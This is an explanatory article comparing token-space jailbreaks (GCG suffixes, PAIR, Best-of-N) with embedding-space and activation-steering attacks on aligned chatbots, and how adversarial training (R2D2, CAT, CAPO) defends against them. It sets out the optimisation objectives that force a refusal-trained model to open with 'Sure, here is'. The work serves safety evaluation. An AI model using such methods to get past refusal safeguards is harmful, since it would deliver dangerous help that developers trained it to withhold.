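# Token-space and embedding-space attacks as tests of language model safety defences

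## How do token attacks and embedding attacks work?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers who offer one as a chatbot train it further to decline certain requests, such as those for malware or instructions for making a weapon. Users soon learned that a role-play story or an odd turn of phrase (a "jailbreak") could draw out an answer that the plain request would not. People had to devise jailbreaks themselves until *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that reliably finds them without human help. Researchers have since proposed many defences, which need to be tested.

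The tester attacks the defended model and counts how often the attack gets a harmful answer. A token attack consists of text, which is all that a chatbot's user can send. An embedding attack bypasses the text and changes the numbers that the model converts text into. The two attacks often give different results for the same defence. A defence may withstand only one of them, and which of two defences does better may depend on the attack used. Much of this difference comes from where each attack enters the model and what it searches for.

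### From a request to an answer

The standard example in this literature is the request "Tell me how to build a bomb", and many of the experiments use Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. For this model, software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The seven words are all common, so each is probably one token. Each token has a number that gives its place in the vocabulary, so the request becomes a list of seven whole numbers.

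Those numbers are only labels, so token 500 need not resemble token 501. The model therefore looks up each number in a table to get a row of 4,096 decimal numbers, called the token's embedding. Seven tokens give 28,672 numbers, and the rest of the model works only on these, not on the text. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns them into new vectors, called the model's internal activations. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

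An attacker can intervene at three points: the text, the input embeddings or a hidden layer. In a text attack, the attacker rewords the request or adds to it, but controls only part of the model's input, because the chat software places the operator's instructions around the user's words. In an embedding attack, the attacker bypasses the lookup table and writes the input vectors directly. In a latent perturbation, the attacker changes the activations at a hidden layer. Anyone with a chat window can attack the text, but the other two attacks require running a copy of the model.

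A threat model specifies in advance what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and how much effort is allowed. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) listed the choices that a test of a language model has to fix, including the system prompt, the position of the attack within the input, the number of tokens the attacker may change, and whether the attack acts on text or on embeddings. They warned that small differences in these choices can produce considerable discrepancies in the results.

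### Three searches for the same answer

All these attacks need a measure of how close they are to success. Write x for the tokens of the request and y for a harmful answer that the attacker has picked. The model builds an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole of y is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The attacker's loss is the negative logarithm, −log P(y | x). The lower the loss, the likelier the answer.

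In practice, the target y is only the opening of a response. Zou and colleagues use "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A harmful request has many possible answers, so requiring one full text would narrow the search needlessly, and a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. Without the restatement, the search could settle on an input that changes the subject and makes the model say "Sure" to something harmless.

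A token-space attack of the suffix kind keeps the request and appends k tokens, s, chosen from the vocabulary V:

minimise −log P(y | x followed by s), over all s in Vᵏ

Other text attacks replace the whole request with a rewording. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on training with both kinds of attack, describes this as the same search over a different set, R(x), which contains the rewordings of x.

An embedding-space attack moves the vectors. Let E(x) stand for the embeddings of the request and δ for the changes, one vector δᵢ for each token:

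minimise −log P(y | E(x) + δ), over all δ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

The radius ε limits how far each embedding can move. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) sets ε to 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding, depending on the model. The moved vectors generally don't match any token, so nobody could type them. Latent perturbation attacks solve the same optimisation problem but add δ to the activations of a hidden layer.

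Without the cap, the search becomes:

minimise −log P(y | E(x) followed by e), over any k vectors e whatever

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) describes an unconstrained attack that leaves the request's embeddings unchanged and appends new ones that can take any value. Optimising the request itself risks overfitting the attack and degrading the model's output.

### Why one search is easy and the other hard

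A suffix of 20 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256²⁰ possibilities, about 10¹⁰². Twenty free embeddings have 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 real-valued coordinates, which allow infinitely many settings. The embedding search is still easier because the attacker can follow a gradient through continuous values but can't move gradually between discrete tokens.

With embeddings the attacker can. One pass forward through the model gives the loss, and one pass backward gives its gradient: for each of the 81,920 coordinates, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The attacker then nudges all the coordinates at once in the helpful direction and repeats. Schwinn and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient, with a fixed step size α:

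e ← e − α · sign(gradient of the loss)

If a radius limits how far each vector can move, the attacker pulls any vector that has gone past it back to the edge after each step. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues used no radius and needed an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes to make Llama 2 7B begin with the target opening, and they succeeded on every request in the set. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacks using a single free embedding succeeded on 99.4% of requests to Vicuna. This count is lenient because it relies on refusal phrases and includes successes at any step of the search.

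Tokens also have a gradient, but the attacker cannot follow it in small steps, because a small step away from one token's embedding ends at a point where there is no token. The attacker has to switch to another token, whose embedding is often far away, and the gradient at the first token is a poor guide to the loss at the second. Optimising the embeddings freely and rounding to the nearest tokens at the end does not help much either. Zou and colleagues tested PEZ, an earlier method that uses this kind of rounding, on making Vicuna produce 100 exact harmful strings, and it produced none. Their own method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), produced 88.

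GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. A 20-token suffix allows about 2.6 million single-token swaps, too many to try them all. The gradient gives each swap a rough score, and the attack keeps the few most promising ones for each position. It then draws a random batch from these, runs the model on each to get the true loss, makes the best swap and starts again. These trial runs take up nearly all the computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per example for GCG shortened to five steps, compared with 10 of each for an embedding attack. A full GCG run takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced a standardised test set of harmful requests, reports a time of 20 minutes per prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre chip.

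Token attacks have the advantage that a text suffix found on one model can work on another. Zou and colleagues found suffixes on small open models that also worked on commercial chatbots. Embeddings cannot be transferred this way because each model has its own embedding table.

Even so, typing the suffix into a chat may not give the model the same tokens that the attack tested. The software splits the whole conversation into tokens again and may merge the suffix's first characters with the end of the request. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such experiments, checks the entire conversation for this problem. Across 3,000 GCG runs, its filter caught 2% more impossible sequences than earlier tools did, and the error affected 94% of the runs. Some published token attack successes therefore cannot be reproduced by typing the text.

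### The text attacks

Most text attacks do without gradients. The ones below recur throughout the literature on defences.

| Attack | How it arrives at a prompt | What the prompt looks like |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Swaps the tokens of an added suffix, with gradients as a shortlist | The request plus a string of gibberish |
| PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) | A second language model rewrites the request repeatedly, guided by the target's replies and a judge's score | Ordinary prose |
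| TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) | A second model explores a branching tree of rewrites | Ordinary prose |
| PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) | A second model rephrases the request with each of several persuasion strategies | Prose that argues for the request |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm crosses and mutates handwritten jailbreaks | A variant of a known jailbreak |
| Best-of-N | Draws random variations of the request until one works | The request with shuffled letters and stray capitals |
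| Diffusion inpainting | A diffusion language model fills in a prompt to fit a fixed answer | Fluent text |
| Human jailbreaks | Places the request in templates that people have circulated online | A role-play or similar frame |

Unlike GCG, PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), needs neither the target model's weights nor a target opening. An attacking model proposes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacking model then uses the prompt, reply and score to try again.

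An ordinary language model gives the probability of an answer given a prompt, whereas the attacker wants a prompt that fits a given answer. Diffusion language models can supply one by inpainting, because they start from a masked or noisy sequence and fill in prompt and answer together over many rounds. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes an attack that overwrites the answer part with the desired harmful answer at every round, so that the model completes a prompt to suit it. The attacker then sends the resulting prompts to the target, which the diffusion model never had access to. If each prompt has a chance α of working, at least one of N works with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. At α = 5%, at least one of fifty prompts works with probability 92%.

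Testers can adjust the strength of an embedding attack by changing its radius. Text attacks have no natural equivalent because, as *AdversariaLLM* points out, a real user may type nearly anything. Testers instead limit effort, measured in queries, computing time or arithmetic operations, and the success rate depends heavily on that limit. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of that year, but used 10,000 draws per request. They described the rise in success with more draws as close to a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that any fixed power law holds, and attributes part of the curve's shape to the hardest requests in a small test set. Either way, a Best-of-N success rate is hard to interpret without the number of draws.

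### Training against an attack

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Its general form nests one optimisation in another:

minimise over the weights θ: the average, over the training data, of the maximum over δ in T(x) of the loss L(θ, x + δ)

In the inner maximization, the attacker searches an allowed set T(x) for the change that does the most damage to the current model. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. The attacker then starts again on the adjusted model.

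For chatbots the damage is a particular harmful answer, so the inner step is one of the searches described above. It yields an altered request x̂. On x̂ the trainer applies two losses, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a slightly different form:

toward loss = −log P(refusal | x̂)

away loss = log P(harmful answer | x̂)

The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In the original version, the away loss was −log(1 − P(harmful answer | x̂)), which levels off at zero once the harmful answer is improbable. The plain logarithm, log P(harmful answer | x̂), has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing the loss by making the harmful answer ever less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues still got a considerably better balance of safety and usefulness with the plain logarithm, and they cap both losses so that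 training does not lower either too far.

A model can satisfy both losses by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added a utility loss, the usual −log P(good answer | request) on harmless conversations, and found that training degenerated without it. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, remains a common side effect, so robustness should be reported together with a measure of ordinary usefulness.

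In this scheme, only the set T(x) depends on the form of the attack. Training with GCG suffixes in T(x) produces a token-trained defence such as R2D2, while training with embedding perturbations produces an embedding-trained defence such as CAT. The inner search runs repeatedly during training, so the compute it needs largely determines which attacks are practical to use.

### Counting successes

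The usual score is the attack success rate, ASR. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behaviour, an attack and a model. The attack produces N prompts, the model answers each, and a judge c marks every answer 1 for harmful or 0 for not:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(answer i, behaviour)

With one prompt per behaviour, the average over behaviours is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. *MIXAT* also reports a stricter measure, the worst-case rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one attack in a set succeeds. On Llama 3 8B with no added defence, the strongest single attack in the set succeeded on 82.5% of requests, and the worst-case rate was 90%.

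Much of this work takes its requests from HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful behaviours on subjects from cybercrime to harassment. Of these, 400 use text alone and 110 include images. Except in copyright cases, an answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if, for example, the malicious code it wrote does not run. This rule is meant to separate a model's safety from its competence. Many experiments use only part of the set. Xhonneux and colleagues test on 40 requests, so each request changes their rates by 2.5 percentage points.

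The HarmBench judge is a Llama 2 13B language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a validation set. But when Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers to GCG prompts, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the model. The HarmBench judge rated Llama 2 weaker than Llama 3, OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 weaker, and human labels showed hardly any difference. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The judges disagree partly because they define success differently. Some count any answer that does not refuse, even an obviously joking piece of fake news.

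*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports, from 6,642 human labels, that judges do little better than chance on answers to adversarial prompts. This overstates the problem for everyday use because the study labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that judges mostly get right. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. A human audit in *Escaping Alignment* found that 79% of the answers flagged by the HarmBench judge were really harmful, compared with 14% for another judge, Granite. Low attack success rates on a modest number of attempts are therefore fairly safe to believe, but judge errors could explain a gap of a few points between two defences. Best-of-N is the most exposed to these errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will raise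 about ten false alarms in 10,000 draws. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for such errors, Best-of-N's lead over other attacks on one model disappeared.

Embedding attacks have their own measurement problem because the search optimises for the opening of the answer, while the judge scores the whole answer. Schwinn and colleagues saw some attacked models begin as intended and then repeat one phrase. The perfect score in their 2023 paper is therefore the rate at which attacks triggered the intended opening, not the attack success rate (ASR) as HarmBench defines it.

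## What must robustness in one space imply about the other?

Every token has an embedding, so an attacker who can write any vectors into 20 positions of the input can also write the embeddings of any 20 tokens there. The model receives the same numbers either way. Let e stand for m free vectors of d coordinates each, and s for a suffix of m tokens from the vocabulary V. Then

lowest loss over all e in (ℝᵈ)ᵐ ≤ lowest loss over all s in Vᵐ

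because every suffix on the right is also one of the candidates on the left. If no m vectors can get a harmful answer out of the model, no m-token suffix can either. And any m-token jailbreak that works is itself a working embedding attack on those m positions.

The argument also applies to tasks unrelated to harm. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), a paper on adapting language models to new tasks by learning input vectors, used it to rank methods by expressiveness. Tuning free embeddings sets an upper bound on what a search over words can achieve, because each word restricts its vector to one entry in the embedding table. Tuning the activations in deeper layers as well is more expressive still.

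Robustness to embedding-space attacks guarantees robustness to token-space attacks only of the same length. A model that withstands any 20 freely chosen vectors could still fall to a 25-token suffix. It could even fall to a 19-token one, because the extra vector still occupies a position, whatever its value.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) shows the gap between the two searches on a harmless goal, making a model answer in German. With 20 free vectors in place of 20 suffix tokens, Gemma 2 2B answered in German on 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen3 1.7B on 28, both better than with the token search. Doubling the strength of the target internal state reduced Qwen3's count to 21, largely because it began to return empty answers. The inequality applies to the best input that exists, but a given search may not find that input, or may optimise a goal that does not quite match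 the wanted text.

### Four tokens in a plane

Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of four tokens: A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). The attacker controls one position, which starts as A. The model gives the harmful answer if the vector in that position falls inside a danger zone, and refuses otherwise. Four such models differ only in where the zone lies.

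| Danger zone | Attack with any vector | Attack with any token | Attack with vectors within 0.1 of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Disc of radius 0.3 around (0.6, 0.6) | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Disc of radius 0.3 around C | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Disc of radius 0.03 around (1.06, 0) | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

In no row does an attack fail with "any vector" but succeed with "any token", as the containment argument requires. The converse does not hold, because a model can be robust to every token and still fail on a free vector. This happens with the disc around (0.6, 0.6). The nearest tokens, A and B, are 0.72 away from its centre, so all four tokens are safe and the model is perfectly robust to text, but a free vector can still land in the disc. With the disc around C, a tester who searches only a small ball around A finds no failure, even though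 typing C breaks the model.

Real models can refuse a request as written but comply when its embeddings are shifted. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that does this while keeping every vector closer to its own token's embedding than to any other token's. Rounding each vector to the nearest token therefore gives back the original request.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a stronger version of the failed converse for hidden layers. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations at every position, for instance to switch off refusal. Prompts are countable, so they can produce only countably many activation vectors, which leaves out nearly all of the space. Under the theorem's assumptions about how the weights are initialised, the probability that a steered activation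 equals one that some prompt produces is zero. An attacker could choose the steering vector to force a match at one position, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

On three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations recovered the ordinary prompts but failed at the first token on every steered prompt. Taking the closest token at each position mostly returned the original prompt, and the model then behaved as if nobody had steered it.

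The theorem concerns exact matches, but a jailbreak can work without one. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. The jailbreak began to work at around 32 examples, while the activations moved further away from the steered ones. So successful steering is not evidence for or against the existence of a text jailbreak.

In one of their tests, a model resisted a token-space attack but not steering. Forcing the reply to begin with the word "Here" broke the ordinary Llama 3 8B on 92.8% of 572 harmful requests, but it never broke a version adversarially trained on latent perturbations. Steering still broke that version on 91%. The scoring only looked for set phrases, but the gap is so large that scoring is unlikely to explain it. Resisting one crude attack also doesn't show that the model resists text attacks in general.

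### How much control one vector gives

A tester can use the containment argument only on a model that withstands free vectors, but unconstrained attacks nearly always succeed. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of OpenAI's reasoning models, suggests that attacks with free vectors might give an upper bound on an attacker's chances. It adds that using a few more vectors soon raises the success rate to nearly 100%, which makes the bound uninformative.

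Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured where this power comes from. Despite the title, the main experiments change the vectors directly after the embedding layer, so they are embedding attacks, with no limit on size. The goal was demanding: the model had to produce a string of t random tokens exactly. For each number a of attacked positions, Fort looked for t_max, the length at which half the attempts succeeded. It grew in proportion:

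t_max = κ · a

The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one attacked position can control. If the attacker can change only a fraction f of each vector's coordinates, or needs one perturbation to work on n texts, the law becomes t_max = κ · f · a / n.

Fort's explanation counts bits. A vector of d numbers at p bits each gives the attacker d · p bits to set, and specifying one output token takes log₂|V| bits. If it takes χ bits of input to fix one bit of output, then

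κ = d · p / (χ · log₂|V|)

For comparison, Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing the first tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position.

| Pythia-70M | Token attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker sets per position | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens dictated per position (κ) | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits needed per output bit (χ) | 8.3 | 21.7 |

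For each input position the attacker controls, the embedding attack is about 200 times as strong as the token attack. An attacker needs eight input tokens to dictate one output token, but can dictate 24 with a single freely chosen embedding vector. Each bit of a token gives 2.6 times as much control as a bit of an embedding, which Fort attributes to the model being trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors. The embedding attacker's advantage comes from having some 525 times as many bits to set. Fort therefore describes tokenisation as itself a powerful defence.

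A counting argument supports this. There are |V|ᵃ possible prompts of length a, where |V| is the vocabulary size. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt has only one continuation, so these prompts can produce at most |V|ᵃ different outputs. Almost all strings longer than a tokens are therefore out of reach for any text attack with a prompt of that length, however good the search.

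The measured numbers are rougher than the law itself. Fort's token search went through the positions once without revising earlier choices, so 0.12 is a lower bound, and a better search would narrow the gap. The token comparison also covers only one very small model. For the five Pythia models χ lies between 15 and 25, which Fort finds remarkably constant, but for Microsoft's Phi-1 it is 49. None of the experiments limited the size of the perturbation, so the law does not describe attacks restricted to small perturbations. A jailbreak also requires much less control over the output than forcing an exact random string, because the model can already write the answer and many wordings would do. At 0.12 output tokens per input token, a 20-token suffix could dictate only two or three random tokens, yet suffixes of about that length do jailbreak chatbots.

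Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, later measured much the same quantity in order to compress text. They placed one trainable vector before a text, froze the model, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. With a single vector, Llama 3.1 8B reached this accuracy on up to 1,568 tokens of prose or 792 tokens of random words. On two of the Pythia models, their figures for random words are close to Fort's, even though the two experiments used different criteria for success. They found 72 tokens to Fort's 70 for the 410-million-parameter model, and 139 to Fort's 128 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

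Kuratov and colleagues found that a vector is limited by the uncertainty it has to remove, not by the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit was about 4,900 bits on prose and 4,500 on random words. The vector itself contains 65,536 bits, or roughly 14 for each bit of uncertainty it removes. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 of them. Among models of about one billion parameters, capacity ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, and newer models tended to hold more. One vector can make a model recite 792 tokens of random words, so it is not surprising that a handful can make it begin with "Sure, here is".

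### How far away is the nearest token?

Embedding-trained defences avoid this problem by restricting training attacks to a small ball. This makes the premise attainable, but the containment argument is then useful only if the ball contains some text.

If two embeddings have the same length L and an angle θ between them, the distance from one to the other is

L · √(2(1 − cos θ))

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so two tokens in random directions are about 1.41 L apart. Xhonneux and colleagues use a radius of 0.1, 0.075 or 0.05 L, depending on the model, which puts a perpendicular token 14, 19 or 28 radii away. Radii of this size are still in use. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes training GPT-2 Small with the same three values.

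Trained embeddings are not random, so the nearest token may be closer than a perpendicular one. If two embeddings of length L have a cosine of 0.5, the distance between them is L, or 10 to 20 radii. At a cosine of 0.9, the distance is still 4.5 to 9 radii. A second token of the same length would fall inside the larger ball only if the cosine exceeded 0.995.

Published measurements are only partly relevant here. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 embeddings to its nearest neighbour. The median is 0.106, the middle 80% lie between 0.072 and 0.134, and the closest pair is 0.030 apart, which is 30 times the radius of 0.001 used in the paper. These measurements can't confirm the figure of 14 to 28, because BERT-tiny is a very small model and each distance is only the largest difference in any one coordinate. They do show that the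 model's token embeddings are well separated.

In larger models, some pairs of tokens are close together. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, give the examples of a word with and without a leading space, and special tokens such as punctuation marks. The estimate of 14 to 28 radii therefore describes a typical pair, not every token's nearest neighbour. But an attacker gains little from adding a space, and Chen and colleagues report that only a small fraction of substitutions change the output so negligibly.

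They also derive a bound that connects embedding distance to real substitutions. Changing a token's embedding and changing the table that holds it can have the same effect on what the next layer receives, so a model that tolerates noise in its weights should tolerate some movement in its input. Add random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights, and let p be the resulting safety score on the original text. After k substitutions, with tokens tᵢ giving way to tᵢ′,

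score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ), where D = √(Σ ‖E(tᵢ) − E(tᵢ′)‖²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5 7B they give p = 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The score then stays above 0.5, their line between safe and harmful, only while D is below about 0.0038. This allows for swaps between nearly identical embeddings and little else. Chen and colleagues call the analysis heuristic, since it considers only the first layer.

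Distance in radii does not measure how hard an attack is to withstand, however. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) points out that a token substitution changes one position, while an attacker working within the ball can move every position at once. If n embeddings each move by 0.1 L, the total displacement is 0.1 L · √n. This equals the displacement of one perpendicular token swap when n reaches 200, but is only 0.26 L for a seven-token request. Withstanding the worst coordinated shift of a long prompt is therefore a hard test, although it still does not include any other text.

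Enlarging the ball to include other tokens is impractical. At a radius of 1.41 L, it would reach a large part of the vocabulary in every position at once, along with everything in between, and training would have to make the model refuse all of it. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied ε on Gemma, up to a maximum of 0.3, larger values made the model more robust but less useful. Even at 0.3, a perpendicular token is almost five radii away.

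### Text that no ball contains

A ball around the embeddings of a seven-token request contains only sequences of seven vectors. Adding a 20-token suffix makes the sequence 27 vectors long, so it lies outside the ball whatever the radius.

Other text attacks move further from the original prompt. A full rewording may share almost no words with it. Many-shot attacks fill the context with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Best-of-N's random capitals look like a small change to a reader, but they shift where the text is split into tokens, and Chen and colleagues state that such attacks fall outside their bound.

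Rewriting a request can also change what counts as a successful attack. In one example from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an attacking model turned a request with an openly dangerous purpose into a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. An informative reply was still relevant to the original request but no longer broke the target model's policy. The distance between the two inputs doesn't determine whether a defence should have blocked that reply.

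### True and measured robustness

Containment is a statement about every possible input, and testers only ever try some of them. Call a request truly vulnerable if at least one allowed input gets a harmful answer to it. An attack success rate counts the requests for which a particular search found such an input within its budget. For the same requests and the same m positions, and with a judge that makes no mistakes:

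measured text ASR ≤ true text vulnerability ≤ true embedding vulnerability

measured embedding ASR ≤ true embedding vulnerability

The measured success rate of an embedding attack can be lower than that of a text attack. Suppose a free embedding attack breaks a defence on 10% of requests and a suffix attack on the same positions breaks it on 30%. Each successful suffix is also a working embedding attack, so the embedding search was weak and missed solutions on at least 20% of the requests. A low embedding rate can support a claim about robustness to text attacks only if the search was good enough to find the solutions that exist. Text searches are known to miss solutions too.

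Restricting the length of the vectors can make an attack harder to optimise. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, the OpenAI study, found that unrestricted vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the normal embedding length, so the experimenters also ran a version that repeatedly pulled them back to the average length. The paper expresses less confidence in that version because there may be a stronger attack that the optimisation did not find.

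So a defence trained in small balls around embedded requests has no guarantee against text attacks. Training adjusts the weights until the model refuses at the attacked points near each request. The same weights process every suffix, role-play and rewording, so the model may learn to refuse those inputs too, or the change may have no effect outside the ball. Only experiments can show whether the robustness generalises. Xhonneux and colleagues test this by training on embedding perturbations and evaluating on GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They leave for future work the settings in which robustness does not carry over.

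## Does training on embedding perturbations stop text attacks?

Developers trained chatbots against text attacks before they tried embedding perturbations, and the results set the standard for the later method, which needs less compute. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench in 2024, trains a model to refuse harmful requests that carry GCG suffixes. But GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt, so computing eight fresh attacks for each of 500 training steps would occupy one A100 for about 1,300 hours.

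R2D2 avoids most of this work by reusing its suffixes. The trainer keeps a pool of 180 requests, each with an attack suffix, and draws eight at each step. It improves each suffix with five rounds of GCG against the current weights, then updates the model using the toward, away and utility losses. The improved suffixes go back into the pool, so GCG resumes from them when those requests are drawn again. Every 50 steps the trainer resets 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. Training started from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, and took 16 hours on eight A100s.

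GCG succeeded against the finished model on 5.9% of requests, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, the next most robust model in the comparison. Every attack succeeded less often against the finished model than against Zephyr 7B, a chatbot built from the same base model, but the improvement was smaller for PAIR and TAP, whose prompts look nothing like a GCG suffix. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models may need to be trained against several different attacks. So even a defence trained on one text attack may not protect against others. If an embedding-trained defence has the same weakness, the use of embeddings is not necessarily the cause.

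### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues kept the general scheme of R2D2 and replaced the GCG suffix with a small shift of the request's own embeddings. They call the method CAT, for continuous adversarial training. One training step goes as follows:

1. The trainer takes a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer to it, and a refusal, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that".
2. Ten steps of projected gradient descent shift the request's embeddings, each within its ball, to make the harmful answer more likely.
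3. The trainer computes the toward and away losses on the shifted request and adds the utility loss on ordinary conversations, which outnumber the harmful requests seven to one.
4. The weights change to reduce the total, and the next attack starts against the new weights.

The paper's appendix lists a radius of 0.3 for CAT on the two smallest models, instead of the 0.1 in the main text, so those models may have been trained with a higher limit on perturbation size.

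The second method, CAPO, drops the ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are written P₀. With x for the plain request and x̂ for the shifted one:

h = log [P(refusal | x̂) / P₀(refusal | x)] − log [P(harmful answer | x̂) / P₀(harmful answer | x)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

h measures how far the model has moved towards refusing, compared with where it began. With β = 0.25, the value used for Google's Gemma 2B, the loss is lowest at h = 2. If the original model makes the refusal ten times as likely as the harmful answer, the loss is lowest when the trained model's odds of refusing the attacked request are about 74 to 1, since e² is about 7.4. Moving further towards refusal raises the loss, so the loss doesn't push the model towards refusing everything. The frozen copy receives only the plain request. In a related version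 of the loss, training became unstable when Xhonneux and colleagues gave the copy the attacked request instead.

CAPO and CAT both need far less computation than R2D2, but the size of the reduction differs between them. Xhonneux and colleagues put a complete R2D2 run at 165.6 million forward and backward passes, a CAPO run at 552,960 and a CAT run at 234,000. Their headline figure of a 299-fold reduction matches CAPO. By the same counts, CAT needs about 708 times fewer passes than R2D2.

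The R2D2 figure assumes 2,000 training steps with 32 attacked requests in each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps with eight. By the same formula, that smaller run needs only about 10 million passes, which reduces the gap to roughly 45 times as many passes as CAT and 19 times as many as CAPO. CAT still takes far less GPU time. At the reported 3.2 seconds per update for Mistral 7B, its 780 updates take about 42 minutes on one A100, while R2D2 used 128 A100-hours.

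### The test on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to five chatbots with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set. The training used none of the three attacks. The table gives the success rate in percent before and after CAT, as plotted in the paper's main results.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
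| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 0 |

CAT lowers GCG's average success rate across the five models from 60% to 6.5% and AutoDAN's from 30% to 1.5%. PAIR's falls only from 51% to 26.5%, and on Phi-3 it does not fall. The pattern resembles R2D2's, although CAT does not train on any suffixes. On Zephyr, R2D2 reduced the success rates of GCG and AutoDAN to zero but left PAIR's at 60%.

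CAPO did better against PAIR, cutting its success rate to zero on Phi-3 and 7.5% on Mistral. CAPO also cut the success rates of the other two attacks to zero on Phi-3. GCG still broke the CAPO version of Mistral on 20% of requests and the CAPO version of Gemma on 17.5%.

The paper reports some of these numbers inconsistently. The chart shows zeros for the CAT version of Zephyr, but an appendix table gives 5% under GCG and 10% under PAIR. The table also gives 12.5% under PAIR for the CAPO version of Gemma, where the chart shows zero. The text gives R2D2's rate under PAIR as 40%, not 60%. These discrepancies don't reverse any result. The test also used only 40 requests, so even zero observed successes would be compatible with an underlying success rate of about 7%.

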